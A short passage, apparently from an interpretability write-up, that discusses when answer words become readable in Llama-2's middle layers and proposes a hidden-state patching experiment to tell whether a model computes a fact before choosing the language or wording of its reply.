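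Neither case clearly covers Gao's factual questions. In Llama-2, the English word for the answer became readable from about the middle of the model in the translation and gap-filling tasks, even when the required word was Chinese. This suggests that a model trained mostly on English needs few extra layers to express an English answer it already has, so a delay in finding the word is unlikely to explain why so many English answers stayed outside the top ten until the last layer. But if the model was going to begin its reply with "The", the answer could be present in the middle layers and still rank low at the output, as "orange" did while Claude copied "crookedly".

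Researchers could separate these cases by asking the same factual question with instructions to reply in English, in Chinese or with a full sentence. They could then pair questions that have different answers and copy hidden states between the versions at each layer. If a copied state changed which fact the reply gave but not its language or opening words, the model would have computed the answer before determining how to express it.
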